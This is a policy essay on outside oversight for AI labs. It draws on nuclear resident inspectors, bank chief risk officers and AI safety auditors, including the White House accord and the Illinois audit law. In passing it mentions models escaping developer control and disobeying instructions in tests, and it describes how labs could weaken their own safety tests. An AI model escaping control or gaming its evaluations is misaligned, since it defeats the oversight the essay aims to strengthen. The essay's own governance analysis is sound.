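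Every site keeps at least two resident inspectors, but visiting teams will do less. One of those teams checks how well a plant finds and fixes its own faults, which was a central weakness at Davis-Besse. According to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, that team will now come every three years, with two inspectors instead of four. Inspectors will also do more work remotely and record fewer findings of very low importance.

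The NRC justified the new system in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) by saying that plants have performed better since the current system began in 2000 and that some inspections took many hours but found very little. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, agreed, arguing in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change* that the new system concentrates on the most important risks and that a plant in trouble will still get extra inspections.

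In April 2026 the NRC also changed how it tests plants' defences against terrorists. It has run mock attacks on each plant every three years. By 2028 the plants will run these drills themselves while the NRC watches, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

Edwin Lyman, a physicist who campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, called the new drills "a stage-managed event". In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he said that the industry had lobbied for years to replace the NRC's drills with its own, and succeeded only after Trump had weakened the NRC. His objection is strongest for the drills, because a company that designs its own test can avoid testing its weakest points. An observer can't see how guards would have handled an attack that the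 company chose not to stage.

The case against fewer routine inspections is less clear. An inspection that rarely finds anything may be a waste of time, and cutting it could free inspectors for more important work. But it may find little because staff take more care when they expect an inspector. A good record can also be misleading, as it was at Davis-Besse. The commission chose to reduce total inspection hours rather than move all the saved hours to riskier areas. It has also told staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work as the NRC's focus "shifts from oversight to licensing".

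### Who would employ inspectors at AI labs

The closest thing to an NRC for AI is a small testing centre in the US Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. It tests models that companies share voluntarily and has no power to license them.

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two anonymous former officials. A month earlier, a news site had reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials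 to move to White House* (2026).

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress test results to help AI companies. Others think that closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money. The report describes no altered results, but outsiders would struggle to detect one because CAISI had stopped publishing its safety reports by August. It also had no permanent director. The government had dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

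Resident inspectors employed by CAISSI would be independent of the labs, but their findings would pass through officials who answer to the White House. A safer design would establish the inspectors' agency under its own law and require it to publish reports on a fixed schedule and also send urgent findings to Congress. The dismissals of inspectors general in 2025 show that a president might ignore such rules. Regular publication would still help, because people would notice if the reports stopped.

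The centre would also need more money. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Placing three inspectors at each of six labs would cost $7.2 million, or 72% of CAISI's budget, if each inspector cost $400,000 in pay, computing and support. A fee of $1.2 million per lab would cover this, and would be a very small expense for the largest labs. The fee should go to the Treasury, as NRC fees do, so that no lab could threaten to withhold it.

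### Legal access without a licence

A nuclear plant needs an NRC licence to operate, and the NRC could shut it down if it turned inspectors away. AI labs need no federal licence to train or release a model, and a lab that lets inspectors in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

Congress could require access without creating a licensing system, but permanent inspectors would raise a constitutional problem. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it listed only four that it had recognised: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and running a junkyard. AI labs might not qualify, and a warrant for one visit would be a poor basis for an inspector who works at the lab every day.

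Congress could avoid much of this problem by making access a condition of something labs want. For example, the government could refuse to buy AI from any lab without a resident inspector. Labs that sell little to the government could decline an inspector, so requiring one as a condition of a licence for the most powerful models would cover more of the risk. But licensing would be a much larger intervention, and if it were slow, it could delay useful models along with dangerous ones.

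Whatever the legal basis, AI inspectors would need to see original records, speak privately to employees and test models themselves. Their agency would also need the power to delay a release or restrict a model's use based on what they found. Otherwise, inspectors could do little except warn people. NRC resident inspectors do not shut reactors down on their own authority, but they report to an agency that can.

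### Whether public pay could attract them

Most federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and leading AI labs pay experienced researchers several times as much. The NRC has faced a milder version of this problem. Since 1981 it has paid resident inspectors on a special scale, initially three steps, or roughly 10%, above the normal one. It also offers bonuses for joining and staying, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. It has still struggled to fill posts.

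Congress could allow a higher pay scale for AI inspectors, as it has for bank regulators. The agency could also copy the NRC and train people who are not yet experts. NRC residents come from the navy, the nuclear industry and universities, and they call on specialists when they need help. An AI resident might be a good software engineer who can read test records and knows when to call an expert in biological weapons or computer security. But a generalist may see a warning sign without recognising it, as happened at Davis-Besse.

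Higher pay at the labs could also tempt inspectors to be lenient in the hope of a job. A two-year ban on joining a lab they had inspected would reduce this temptation but make inspectors harder to recruit.

### What "on site" means for software

A reactor stays in one place, where an inspector can walk around it, but an AI lab may train a model in several data centres, run copies in others and make its main decisions in an office hundreds of miles away. An inspector would learn very little about what the model can do by looking at the computers. An AI lab's inspector would need a desk near the people who build and test models, and an account on the systems they use.

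| Resident's work at a nuclear plant | Possible equivalent at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Read the control room log | Read original records of training runs and of how staff use unreleased models |
| Watch a safety test | Watch tests for dangerous abilities and repeat a sample of them |
| Check the plant's list of faults | Read internal incident reports and check the repairs |
| Visit at night without warning | Check AI agents that run overnight with few people watching |
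| Hear employees' concerns | Keep a private office and a phone line that the lab cannot monitor |

An inspector could do much of this remotely, but the NRC still calls on-site inspection "the most effective and preferred method". The main reason to work at a lab would be to meet its staff. An engineer may mention a worrying result over lunch but hesitate to put it in an email. An inspector on site would also find it easier to notice when managers rush a test or leave someone out of a meeting.

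The inspector would rely on systems that the lab controlled. If the lab offered only summaries, or kept some projects on a separate network, the inspector could miss a dangerous model. The law should therefore require labs to list every large training run, and the inspector should compare this list with the data centres' records of computer use. Inspectors could test a model on the lab's computers, provided they could confirm that it was the version the lab planned to release. They would not need their own copies, which thieves might steal.

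Software also changes faster than a reactor. A lab can retrain a model or remove a safeguard in a day, so a quarterly report might describe a system that no longer exists. Resident inspectors could help more than visiting auditors because they would be there when the changes happened. The lab should have to tell the inspectors about major changes in advance, and the inspectors should check a sample of smaller ones.

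Rotating inspectors would be easier at AI labs than at nuclear plants. Several of the largest US labs have offices in or near San Francisco, so many inspectors could change labs without moving house. This would remove much of the burden that led the NRC to loosen its limit, and an AI agency could rotate inspectors every three or four years. However, each move would take an inspector who knew one lab's secrets to a competitor. Federal employees already face criminal penalties for revealing trade secrets, but labs would probably also want a gap between postings. The inspector could spend that time at the agency's headquarters, reviewing other residents' findings.

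## Chief risk officers at banks

A chief risk officer is a senior bank employee who sets limits on the bank's risks and checks that other managers stay within them. Unlike a nuclear plant's resident inspector, a risk officer works for the organization being overseen, as an AI lab's head of safety does. This makes the role the closest of the four US arrangements to internal oversight at a lab. Bank regulators try to make risk officers more independent by giving the board a role in their reporting, pay and removal.

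James Lam was probably the first chief risk officer, taking the title at the finance company GE Capital in 1993. Many large banks created the post over the next 15 years, and US regulators wrote detailed rules for it after the 2008 financial crisis.

### How risk limits work

A bank's board decides how much risk the bank should take overall. The risk officer's staff help turn that decision into limits for each part of the bank. Suppose the board will accept a loss of up to $400 million if interest rates rise by two percentage points. The bank might allow the unit that holds its bonds to lose $250 million and the mortgage unit $100 million, and leave the other $50 million unassigned.

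Risk staff regularly recalculate what each unit would lose. If the bond unit's potential loss reaches $270 million, its managers have to sell bonds, buy protection against higher interest rates or ask for a higher limit. The risk officer reports the breach to more senior managers and, if it is serious, to the board.

Bankers call the wider system the "three lines of defence". The units that make loans and trades manage their own risks, the risk officer's staff check those units, and internal auditors check both.

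### Regulation YY

The Federal Reserve, which supervises the parent companies of US banks, adopted its main rule on risk officers in 2014 as part of Regulation YY. The rule now requires parent companies with at least $100 billion in assets to appoint a chief risk officer who has managed risks at large, complex financial firms.

The chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The committee must meet at least once a quarter and receive regular reports from the officer. The committee's only job must be overseeing risk, so a bank cannot hand the work to its audit committee.

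The officer's pay must be "consistent with providing an objective assessment" of the bank's risks. A bonus that depended mainly on trading profits would probably conflict with this requirement, but the regulation sets no formula and does not ban bonuses or payment in shares.

The risk committee is less independent than an audit committee. Only its chair has to be an independent director, and the chair cannot have worked for the company in the past three years or be a close relative of a recent executive. Only one member needs experience managing risk at a large financial firm.

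Regulation YY also has no provision on removing the chief risk officer. A chief executive could dismiss the officer without the risk committee's consent and still comply with this part of the rule, provided the company appointed a qualified successor. The rule sets no deadline for filling a vacancy.

### Guidelines on appointment and dismissal

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with a national charter, has guidelines for large banks. Under these guidelines, the board or its risk committee should approve every decision to appoint or remove the chief risk officer, as well as the officer's yearly pay. The officer should rank one level below the chief executive and have unrestricted access to the board. No executive who runs a money-making unit should oversee the risk staff.

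Under the guidelines, risk staff should also tell the board or its risk committee when their assessment of a risk differs significantly from the chief executive's, or when the chief executive ignores the bank's risk rules or lets other managers ignore them. Because the regulator describes this as part of the job, it is harder for a chief executive to call it disloyal.

These guidelines are weaker than a regulation but stronger than advice. The OCC must demand a plan to fix the problem if a bank breaks a safety regulation issued under the same law, but it can choose whether to demand one if a bank falls short of a guideline (OCC, 2014). Once it does, the bank has 30 days to submit the plan. If the plan is inadequate or the bank fails to carry it out, the OCC can issue a public order and enforce it with fines or in court.

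The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators from around the world, advises a bank that removes its chief risk officer to disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator (*Corporate governance principles for banks*, 2015). That discussion can include details that the bank could not publish without revealing confidential business. The committee has no power over banks, so its advice takes effect only where national regulators adopt it.

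| | Regulation YY | OCC guidelines | Basel principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | The OCC can choose to enforce them | None unless a country adopts them |
| Appointment | Company must appoint a qualified officer | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves |
| Reporting | To chief executive and risk committee | Unrestricted access to the board | Direct access to the board, without executives present |
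| Pay | Must fit an objective assessment of risk | Board or risk committee approves | Board or risk committee approves |
| Removal | No specific protection | Board or risk committee approves | Board approves, bank announces it and tells the regulator why |

### Fewer banks may have to comply

In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for banks covered by its guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion. The change would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight, and the number of banking groups they belong to from 31 to five.

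The OCC argued that the guidelines were too prescriptive for most banks. It expected smaller banks to design better systems for their own risks, and their boards to spend less time on paperwork. It also asked whether it should abolish the guidelines.

Most of the 30 banks that would drop out belong to groups large enough to be covered by Regulation YY, and those groups would still need a risk officer who reports to a board committee. But the banks would no longer be subject to the guideline that requires board approval to remove a risk officer. The OCC could still apply the guidelines to an unusually complex bank below the threshold, though it expects to do so only in "extraordinary circumstances".

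The final rules that the OCC had published for 2026 by early September did not include the new threshold. In April, however, the OCC abolished separate guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from a crisis.

The Federal Reserve is also reconsidering its thresholds. In June, *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says* (Roland, 2026) reported that the Fed wanted them to reflect inflation and economic growth. In October, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported that banks would have to be bigger before tougher standards applied. On December 1 the Fed was still developing a proposal to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

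If the Fed included Regulation YY's $100 billion threshold, the change would probably be much smaller than the OCC's. The Fed last raised that threshold in 2019, from $50 billion. Adjusting it for inflation since then would give roughly $130 billion, or about $150 billion if adjusted for economic growth instead.

### Stronger risk officers and the 2008 crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks with more powerful risk officers took less risk. They built a yearly index for more than 70 of the largest US bank holding companies, the parent companies that Regulation YY now covers. Four of its six parts concerned the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was a top executive, whether they were among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned how experienced and how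 active the board's risk committee was.

Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which the study measured as the average fall in share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

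Cautious banks may pay their risk officers more, in which case the officer's status would be a sign of caution and not its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this by comparing each bank with itself over time. That removes fixed differences between banks, but a bank that became more cautious might have promoted its risk officer and cut its risks in the same few years.

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied 372 US banks between July 2007 and December 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and a higher return on equity than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

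The study supports having risk officers report directly to the board, but it does not test Regulation YY's exact arrangement, in which the officer also reports to the chief executive. It covers only one crisis. Banks also chose their own reporting lines, so better-run banks may have been more likely to choose reporting to the board.

The same study found that standard measures of good governance, such as a more independent board, mostly had no clear link to banks' performance in the crisis or were associated with worse performance. One explanation is that boards acting for shareholders had encouraged profitable risks before 2007. A risk officer who reports to such a board may be independent of the chief executive, but the board may still not want to hear the officer's warnings.

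### Risk officers and risky derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) tracked the use of derivatives at 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Banks held more of the newer and riskier kinds after they appointed chief risk officers.

The study gives two explanations. Many risk officers saw their job as earning the best return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed to offer a way to do that. Traders may also have watched their own risks less carefully once that was somebody else's job. Psychologists call a similar effect in individuals "moral licensing", where doing something good makes people feel freer to misbehave afterwards.

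A bank that planned to expand into derivatives might also have hired a risk officer first because it knew it would need one. Holding more derivatives does not always make a bank riskier, since it can use them to insure its loans.

The findings are easier to reconcile when we consider the type of risk officer. Pernell and colleagues studied what happened when a bank appointed a risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli gave a high score only to banks whose risk officer was senior, well paid and backed by a capable committee. A hypothetical group of 60 banks shows how both results could be true.

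| Type of bank (invented figures) | Number of banks | Risky derivatives per bank |
|---|---|---|
| No risk officer | 10 | $10 billion |
| Weak risk officer | 30 | $16 billion |
| Strong risk officer | 20 | $6 billion |

The 50 banks with a risk officer hold an average of $12 billion each, compared with $10 billion at banks without one. But banks with a strong officer average only $6 billion, compared with $14.5 billion at all other banks. A weak officer might make things worse by reassuring people without restraining them.

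This explanation fits the published results but remains a guess. Researchers could test it by grouping the officers in the derivatives study by pay, rank and access to the board. If banks with strong officers also bought more risky derivatives, then giving an officer more independence would not solve the problem Pernell and colleagues describe.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore ran the department that checked regulatory risks at HBOS, a British bank. He later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its sales culture was dangerous. In late 2004 the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. Moore said the new head of risk came from a sales job and had never managed risk.

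Moore claimed unfair dismissal, and HBOS settled in 2005 on condition that he kept quiet. HBOS had also asked KPMG, its own auditor, to investigate his allegations, and KPMG sided with the bank. Crosby was then on the board of the Financial Services Authority, which regulated HBOS.

Lloyds took over HBOS during the 2008 crisis, and the British government had to put billions of pounds into the combined bank. Moore first spoke publicly in February 2009. Crosby denied dismissing him for raising concerns, but resigned from the regulator the next day.

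In 2013 a parliamentary commission called the risk function at HBOS "a cardinal area of weakness". It found that the heads of risk lacked experience, had less status than the managers they checked, and knew that their best chance of promotion was elsewhere in the bank. Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures similar weaknesses.

Keeping Moore might not have saved HBOS, because his work mostly concerned how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, while its largest losses came from lending to companies. The case is more useful as evidence of how a bank can silence an overseer. If Moore had been the chief risk officer, the OCC's guidelines would have required the board to approve his dismissal, and the Basel principles would have called for the bank to disclose it publicly. But a board that trusted Crosby might have approved it, and the regulator was poorly placed to hear Moore's complaint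 because Crosby sat on its board too.

### JPMorgan's trading loss

In 2012 a London unit of JPMorgan Chase that invested the bank's spare cash lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The press nicknamed one of the unit's traders "the London Whale" because his positions were so large. JPMorgan had a bank-wide chief risk officer and a risk committee on its board. The unit also got its own chief risk officer early that year, but he had little experience managing risk.

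JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office also had many risk limits. A U.S. Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the office had broken them more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly responded by raising the limits or disputing the measurements, and the trades continued.

The most important change was to the way JPMorgan measured risk. The bank used "value at risk", an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on 95% of days. In January 2012 the unit adopted a new model for calculating it, and the figure fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders' positions were as dangerous as before. A specialist working for the unit had built the model, which contained errors and ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand.

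The risk officers had many warnings but did not stop the traders. Having the officers report to the board would have helped only if somebody had passed on the breaches and the board's committee had understood them. JPMorgan's managers told the board about the problem late, and the Senate report criticised the bank for keeping information from the OCC's examiners, some of whom worked inside the bank.

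### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Its parent company had about $210 billion in assets, so Regulation YY required it to have a chief risk officer. But Laura Izurieta stopped doing that job in April 2022, and the bank took about eight months to replace her, during which interest rates rose sharply. Most outsiders learned of the vacancy only from a document the bank filed days before it failed.

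The bank had invested its customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. When it announced that it had sold some of them at a loss, customers withdrew $42 billion in one day.

The vacancy probably made the problem worse, but it did not create it. The bank bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a risk officer. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank had broken its limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In 2022 the bank changed its model's assumptions to ones that made the risk look smaller, much as JPMorgan's unit had done ten years earlier. The board's risk committee met 18 times that year, up from seven in 2021.

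The Fed's examiners had noticed many of the weaknesses. The bank had 31 open warnings from them when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, but the examiners had been slow to force it to act. Jeremy Newell told a congressional hearing in 2023 that examiners focused too much on a bank's procedures and too little on its financial risks. The OCC quoted him when it proposed to narrow its guidelines.

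Newell has a point, because the danger at Silicon Valley Bank was visible in the value of its bonds, and a full set of committees and policies would not have changed that. But the procedures he criticised included the bank's risk limits, which had correctly signalled trouble for years.

### A head of safety with a risk officer's protections

An AI lab could copy most of these protections without a new law. Its head of safety would rank one level below the chief executive, and no executive in charge of products or sales would oversee the safety staff. A board committee would approve the head of safety's appointment, pay and removal. The head of safety would have to tell the committee about any serious disagreement with the chief executive over a model's risks.

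A lab's committee should be stronger than Regulation YY requires. All of its members could be independent of management, as on an audit committee, and several should understand AI well enough to question a test result. Managers could keep JPMorgan's committee uninformed even though it had the right place in the organisation, so a lab's committee should see every breach of a safety limit directly and meet the head of safety without the chief executive present.

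Pay needs care at AI labs, where senior staff often own shares. Suppose a head of safety earns $600,000 a year and owns $10 million of the lab's shares. If delaying a model would cut the share price by 5%, recommending the delay would cost this person $500,000, or most of a year's salary. The lab could pay the head of safety mainly in cash, or release the shares only several years after the person leaves. Releasing the shares later would still tie the person's wealth to the lab, but short-term falls in the price would matter less.

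The lab should also adopt the Basel advice on dismissal. It could announce within a few days that its head of safety had left, and give its reasons privately to a regulator. The departing person should be free to give the regulator their own account, since a confidentiality agreement like Moore's would leave the regulator with only the lab's version. The lab should also announce when a head of safety stops doing the job but stays on the payroll, as Izurieta did for several months.

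Finally, people who want to release a model should not be able to loosen the test it has to pass. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both made their risks look smaller by changing a risk model. A lab may have good reasons to change a safety test, because tests go out of date quickly. It could run both the old and new tests on the next release and give the committee both sets of results before dropping the old test.

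### What stands behind a risk officer

Banks have other defences when a risk officer fails, and AI labs lack most of them. Government examiners can read a bank's internal risk reports, question its staff, ask a departing risk officer what happened, and order the bank to make changes. The federal centre that tests AI models sees only what companies choose to share and cannot give them orders.

The protection that examiners offer may also be shrinking at banks. In August 2026, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, adopted standards that focus examinations on material financial risks, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (Sanneh, 2026). Examiners may therefore pay less attention to a risk officer's independence, at least until the bank's finances suffer.

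Capital rules are another defence. A bank must fund part of its business with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors do. If a bank has $100 of loans and bonds, funded by $92 of deposits and $8 from shareholders, it can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns. JPMorgan made a record profit of about $21 billion in 2012 despite its embarrassing loss that year.

Nothing like a bank's capital protects the public from an AI lab's mistakes. A lab could hold money or insurance to compensate victims, which would also give it a financial reason to be careful, but money cannot undo deaths from a biological weapon. Releasing a model to a small group first is closer to what capital does for a bank, because it limits the damage from a mistake. This works only if the lab can withdraw the model, which it cannot do after publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed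 to run a copy.

Measurement is the hardest part to transfer to AI labs. A bank can soon find out whether its risk estimates are wrong. If its 95% value-at-risk figure is right, losses should exceed it on about 5% of trading days, or 12 or 13 days a year. If they exceed it on 25 days, the risk officer has strong evidence to show the board that the model underestimates risk.

A lab's worst accidents would be much rarer than a bank's losses. Suppose a head of safety thinks each new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, while the chief executive thinks the chance is 0.1%. The chance of no disaster in 20 releases is 82% if the head of safety is right and 98% if the chief executive is right. Twenty safe releases would therefore do little to settle their disagreement, although the chief executive could easily present them as proof of the lower estimate.

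Labs can take some useful measurements, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request, how often it disobeys instructions in a test, and how many minor incidents happen after release. They could set limits on these figures, as banks do with theirs, and a breach could automatically pause a release until the board committee had reviewed it. But nobody knows exactly how such figures relate to the chance of a disaster, so a head of safety will often have to rely on judgment where a risk officer could point to a loss. Protection from dismissal is therefore more important at a lab than at a bank, because a chief executive who dislikes a judgment can more easily claim it was poor.

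The derivatives study also suggests a danger in appointing a head of safety at all. Engineers might take less care if they assumed the safety staff would catch their mistakes. Under the OCC's guidelines, the units that take risks remain responsible for managing them. A lab could likewise require the team that builds a model to present evidence that the model is safe, and have the head of safety look for what the team missed.

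## Outside safety auditors at AI labs

Several AI labs already let outside groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, test their models for dangerous abilities. The lab normally picks the group, decides what it may see and for how long, and need not invite it back. Outside checks should become more regular because, in 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors, and Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits of the largest AI developers. Under both the promise and the law, a lab can still choose its own auditor.

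### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Later announcements name xAI's owner, SpaceX, instead of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, were not among the six.

The accord is only two pages long. Each company agreed to set up four layers of checks, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

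1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. *An internal team.* This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor.* An independent "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
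4. *A board committee.* An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer matters most for the auditor's independence, because it takes the auditor's report beyond the managers.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies accepted that turning the commitments into law later might make sense.

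The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, by December 31, 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it plans to introduce its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no deadline applies to the audits themselves.

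These deadlines require a company to hire its auditor a month before its board committee is due to meet. If the company does not already have a suitable committee, managers will probably choose the auditor. The auditor may also start work before the company has set minimum standards for the controls being audited.

The accord does not specify who at the company selects the auditor, sets the fee or can end the contract. The board committee oversees the auditor but, unlike a listed company's audit committee, has no clear power to hire or dismiss one. An AI company could let its head of product choose the safety auditor, and replace the auditor after an unwelcome report, without clearly breaking the accord.

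Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the related criticism that the accord does not define who is qualified to do an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and could gain business if the rules excluded less established competitors. But the gaps she describes are real, and anyone can check them against the accord's text.

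Desai also warns that a lab and its auditor might agree to examine very little, and that customers might mistake a good result for approval of the whole system. Suppose a lab has 40 safety controls, eight of which do not work, and the auditor has time to test 10. If the auditor picks 10 at random, there is about a 92% chance that at least one is faulty. If managers who know which controls are weak pick the 10, the chance could be zero. In both cases the auditor could truthfully report that it tested a quarter of the controls. A board committee that wants an independent audit therefore needs to control both who the auditor is and what the auditor examines.

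### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Illinois became the third state to pass a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Trump administration strongly opposes such state laws.

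The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028. A company that grows large enough to qualify after that gets 90 days before the requirement applies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit if a developer meets two tests. The developer must have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with little revenue would not need an audit, even if its model were very powerful and dangerous.

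**What the auditor checks**

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that one incident involving a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

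The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules on this framework and related public reports. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

Developers write their own frameworks and set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities. A lab could therefore pass its audit by following a weak framework. This is less of a problem in financial auditing, because a company cannot write its own accounting standards.

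**What counts as independent.** A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor's report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages them.

The Illinois act does not define "financial interest". An audit firm that owned shares in a lab would almost certainly have one. It is less clear whether a firm that earned $5 million a year advising the lab on its safeguards would. Unlike the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Illinois act does not list banned services. It also does not expressly bar individual auditors from owning shares in the lab.

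The rule on pay prevents a lab from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract.

The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the lab has published in redacted form. The lab can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits may be sensible for documents that would help someone steal a model, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to prove later what a document contained.

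The act does not specifically give auditors a right to test models or interview staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, and a lab could reply that "materials" means documents and data.

**Who sees the report.** The auditor gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can.

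The act doesn't make clear whether state officials can demand the full report. One part gives them access "with redactions", while another exempts unredacted copies they hold from public records requests. If they can see only the redacted version, they will find it hard to judge whether a lab has hidden an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the largest labs. The act sets no penalty for receiving a bad report, but a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a bad report could provide the evidence.

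The main gap concerns disputes between a lab and its auditor. The act does not limit when a lab may dismiss its auditor, and the duty to publish begins only when the lab receives the report. If an auditor told a lab in September that the draft report would describe serious failures, the lab could end the contract, hire another firm and publish only the second firm's report. The lab would still have had its yearly audit, and the act would not require it to mention the first firm.

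Illinois could close this gap with a rule like the SEC's on changes of auditor, under which the departing firm's account of the change would go to the attorney general. A bolder reform would have the state's emergency management agency pay the auditors itself, much as the researchers in Gujarat did from their central pool. Large developers must already pay the agency a share of the cost of running the act, and Illinois could expand this charge to cover audits.

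### Bills in California, Virginia and Congress

Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused more on the auditors than on the labs. The original version of one, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model harmed someone, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a certifier that lost its independence from the AI industry.

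Under this arrangement, the state would have decided which organisations could act as certifiers, and developers would have chosen among them. But certifiers might have competed for developers' business by being lenient, and the legal defence would have made a lenient certificate more valuable. The attorney general would have needed to identify a lax certifier before a model it had certified hurt somebody.

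AB 1405 was more modest. It proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency before doing audits required by state law. Enrolment would not make auditors independent, but the bill would also give the public a way to report their misconduct.

Neither California bill became law in 2025. In 2026, Virginia's HB 797 addressed the related idea of independent verification. Illinois became the first state to require audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 that July.

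A federal law could eventually replace much of this. On July 23, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Republican and Democratic cosponsors. It would set national rules on independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act.

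OpenAI supports a bill that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A lab can have good reasons to want audits, since they could show customers that its safety claims are true and force careless competitors to do the same work. It may also prefer one federal rule to a patchwork of state rules, which the bill's sponsors say they want to avoid. So we cannot infer from a lab's support for audits in general that it would accept an auditor it had not chosen.

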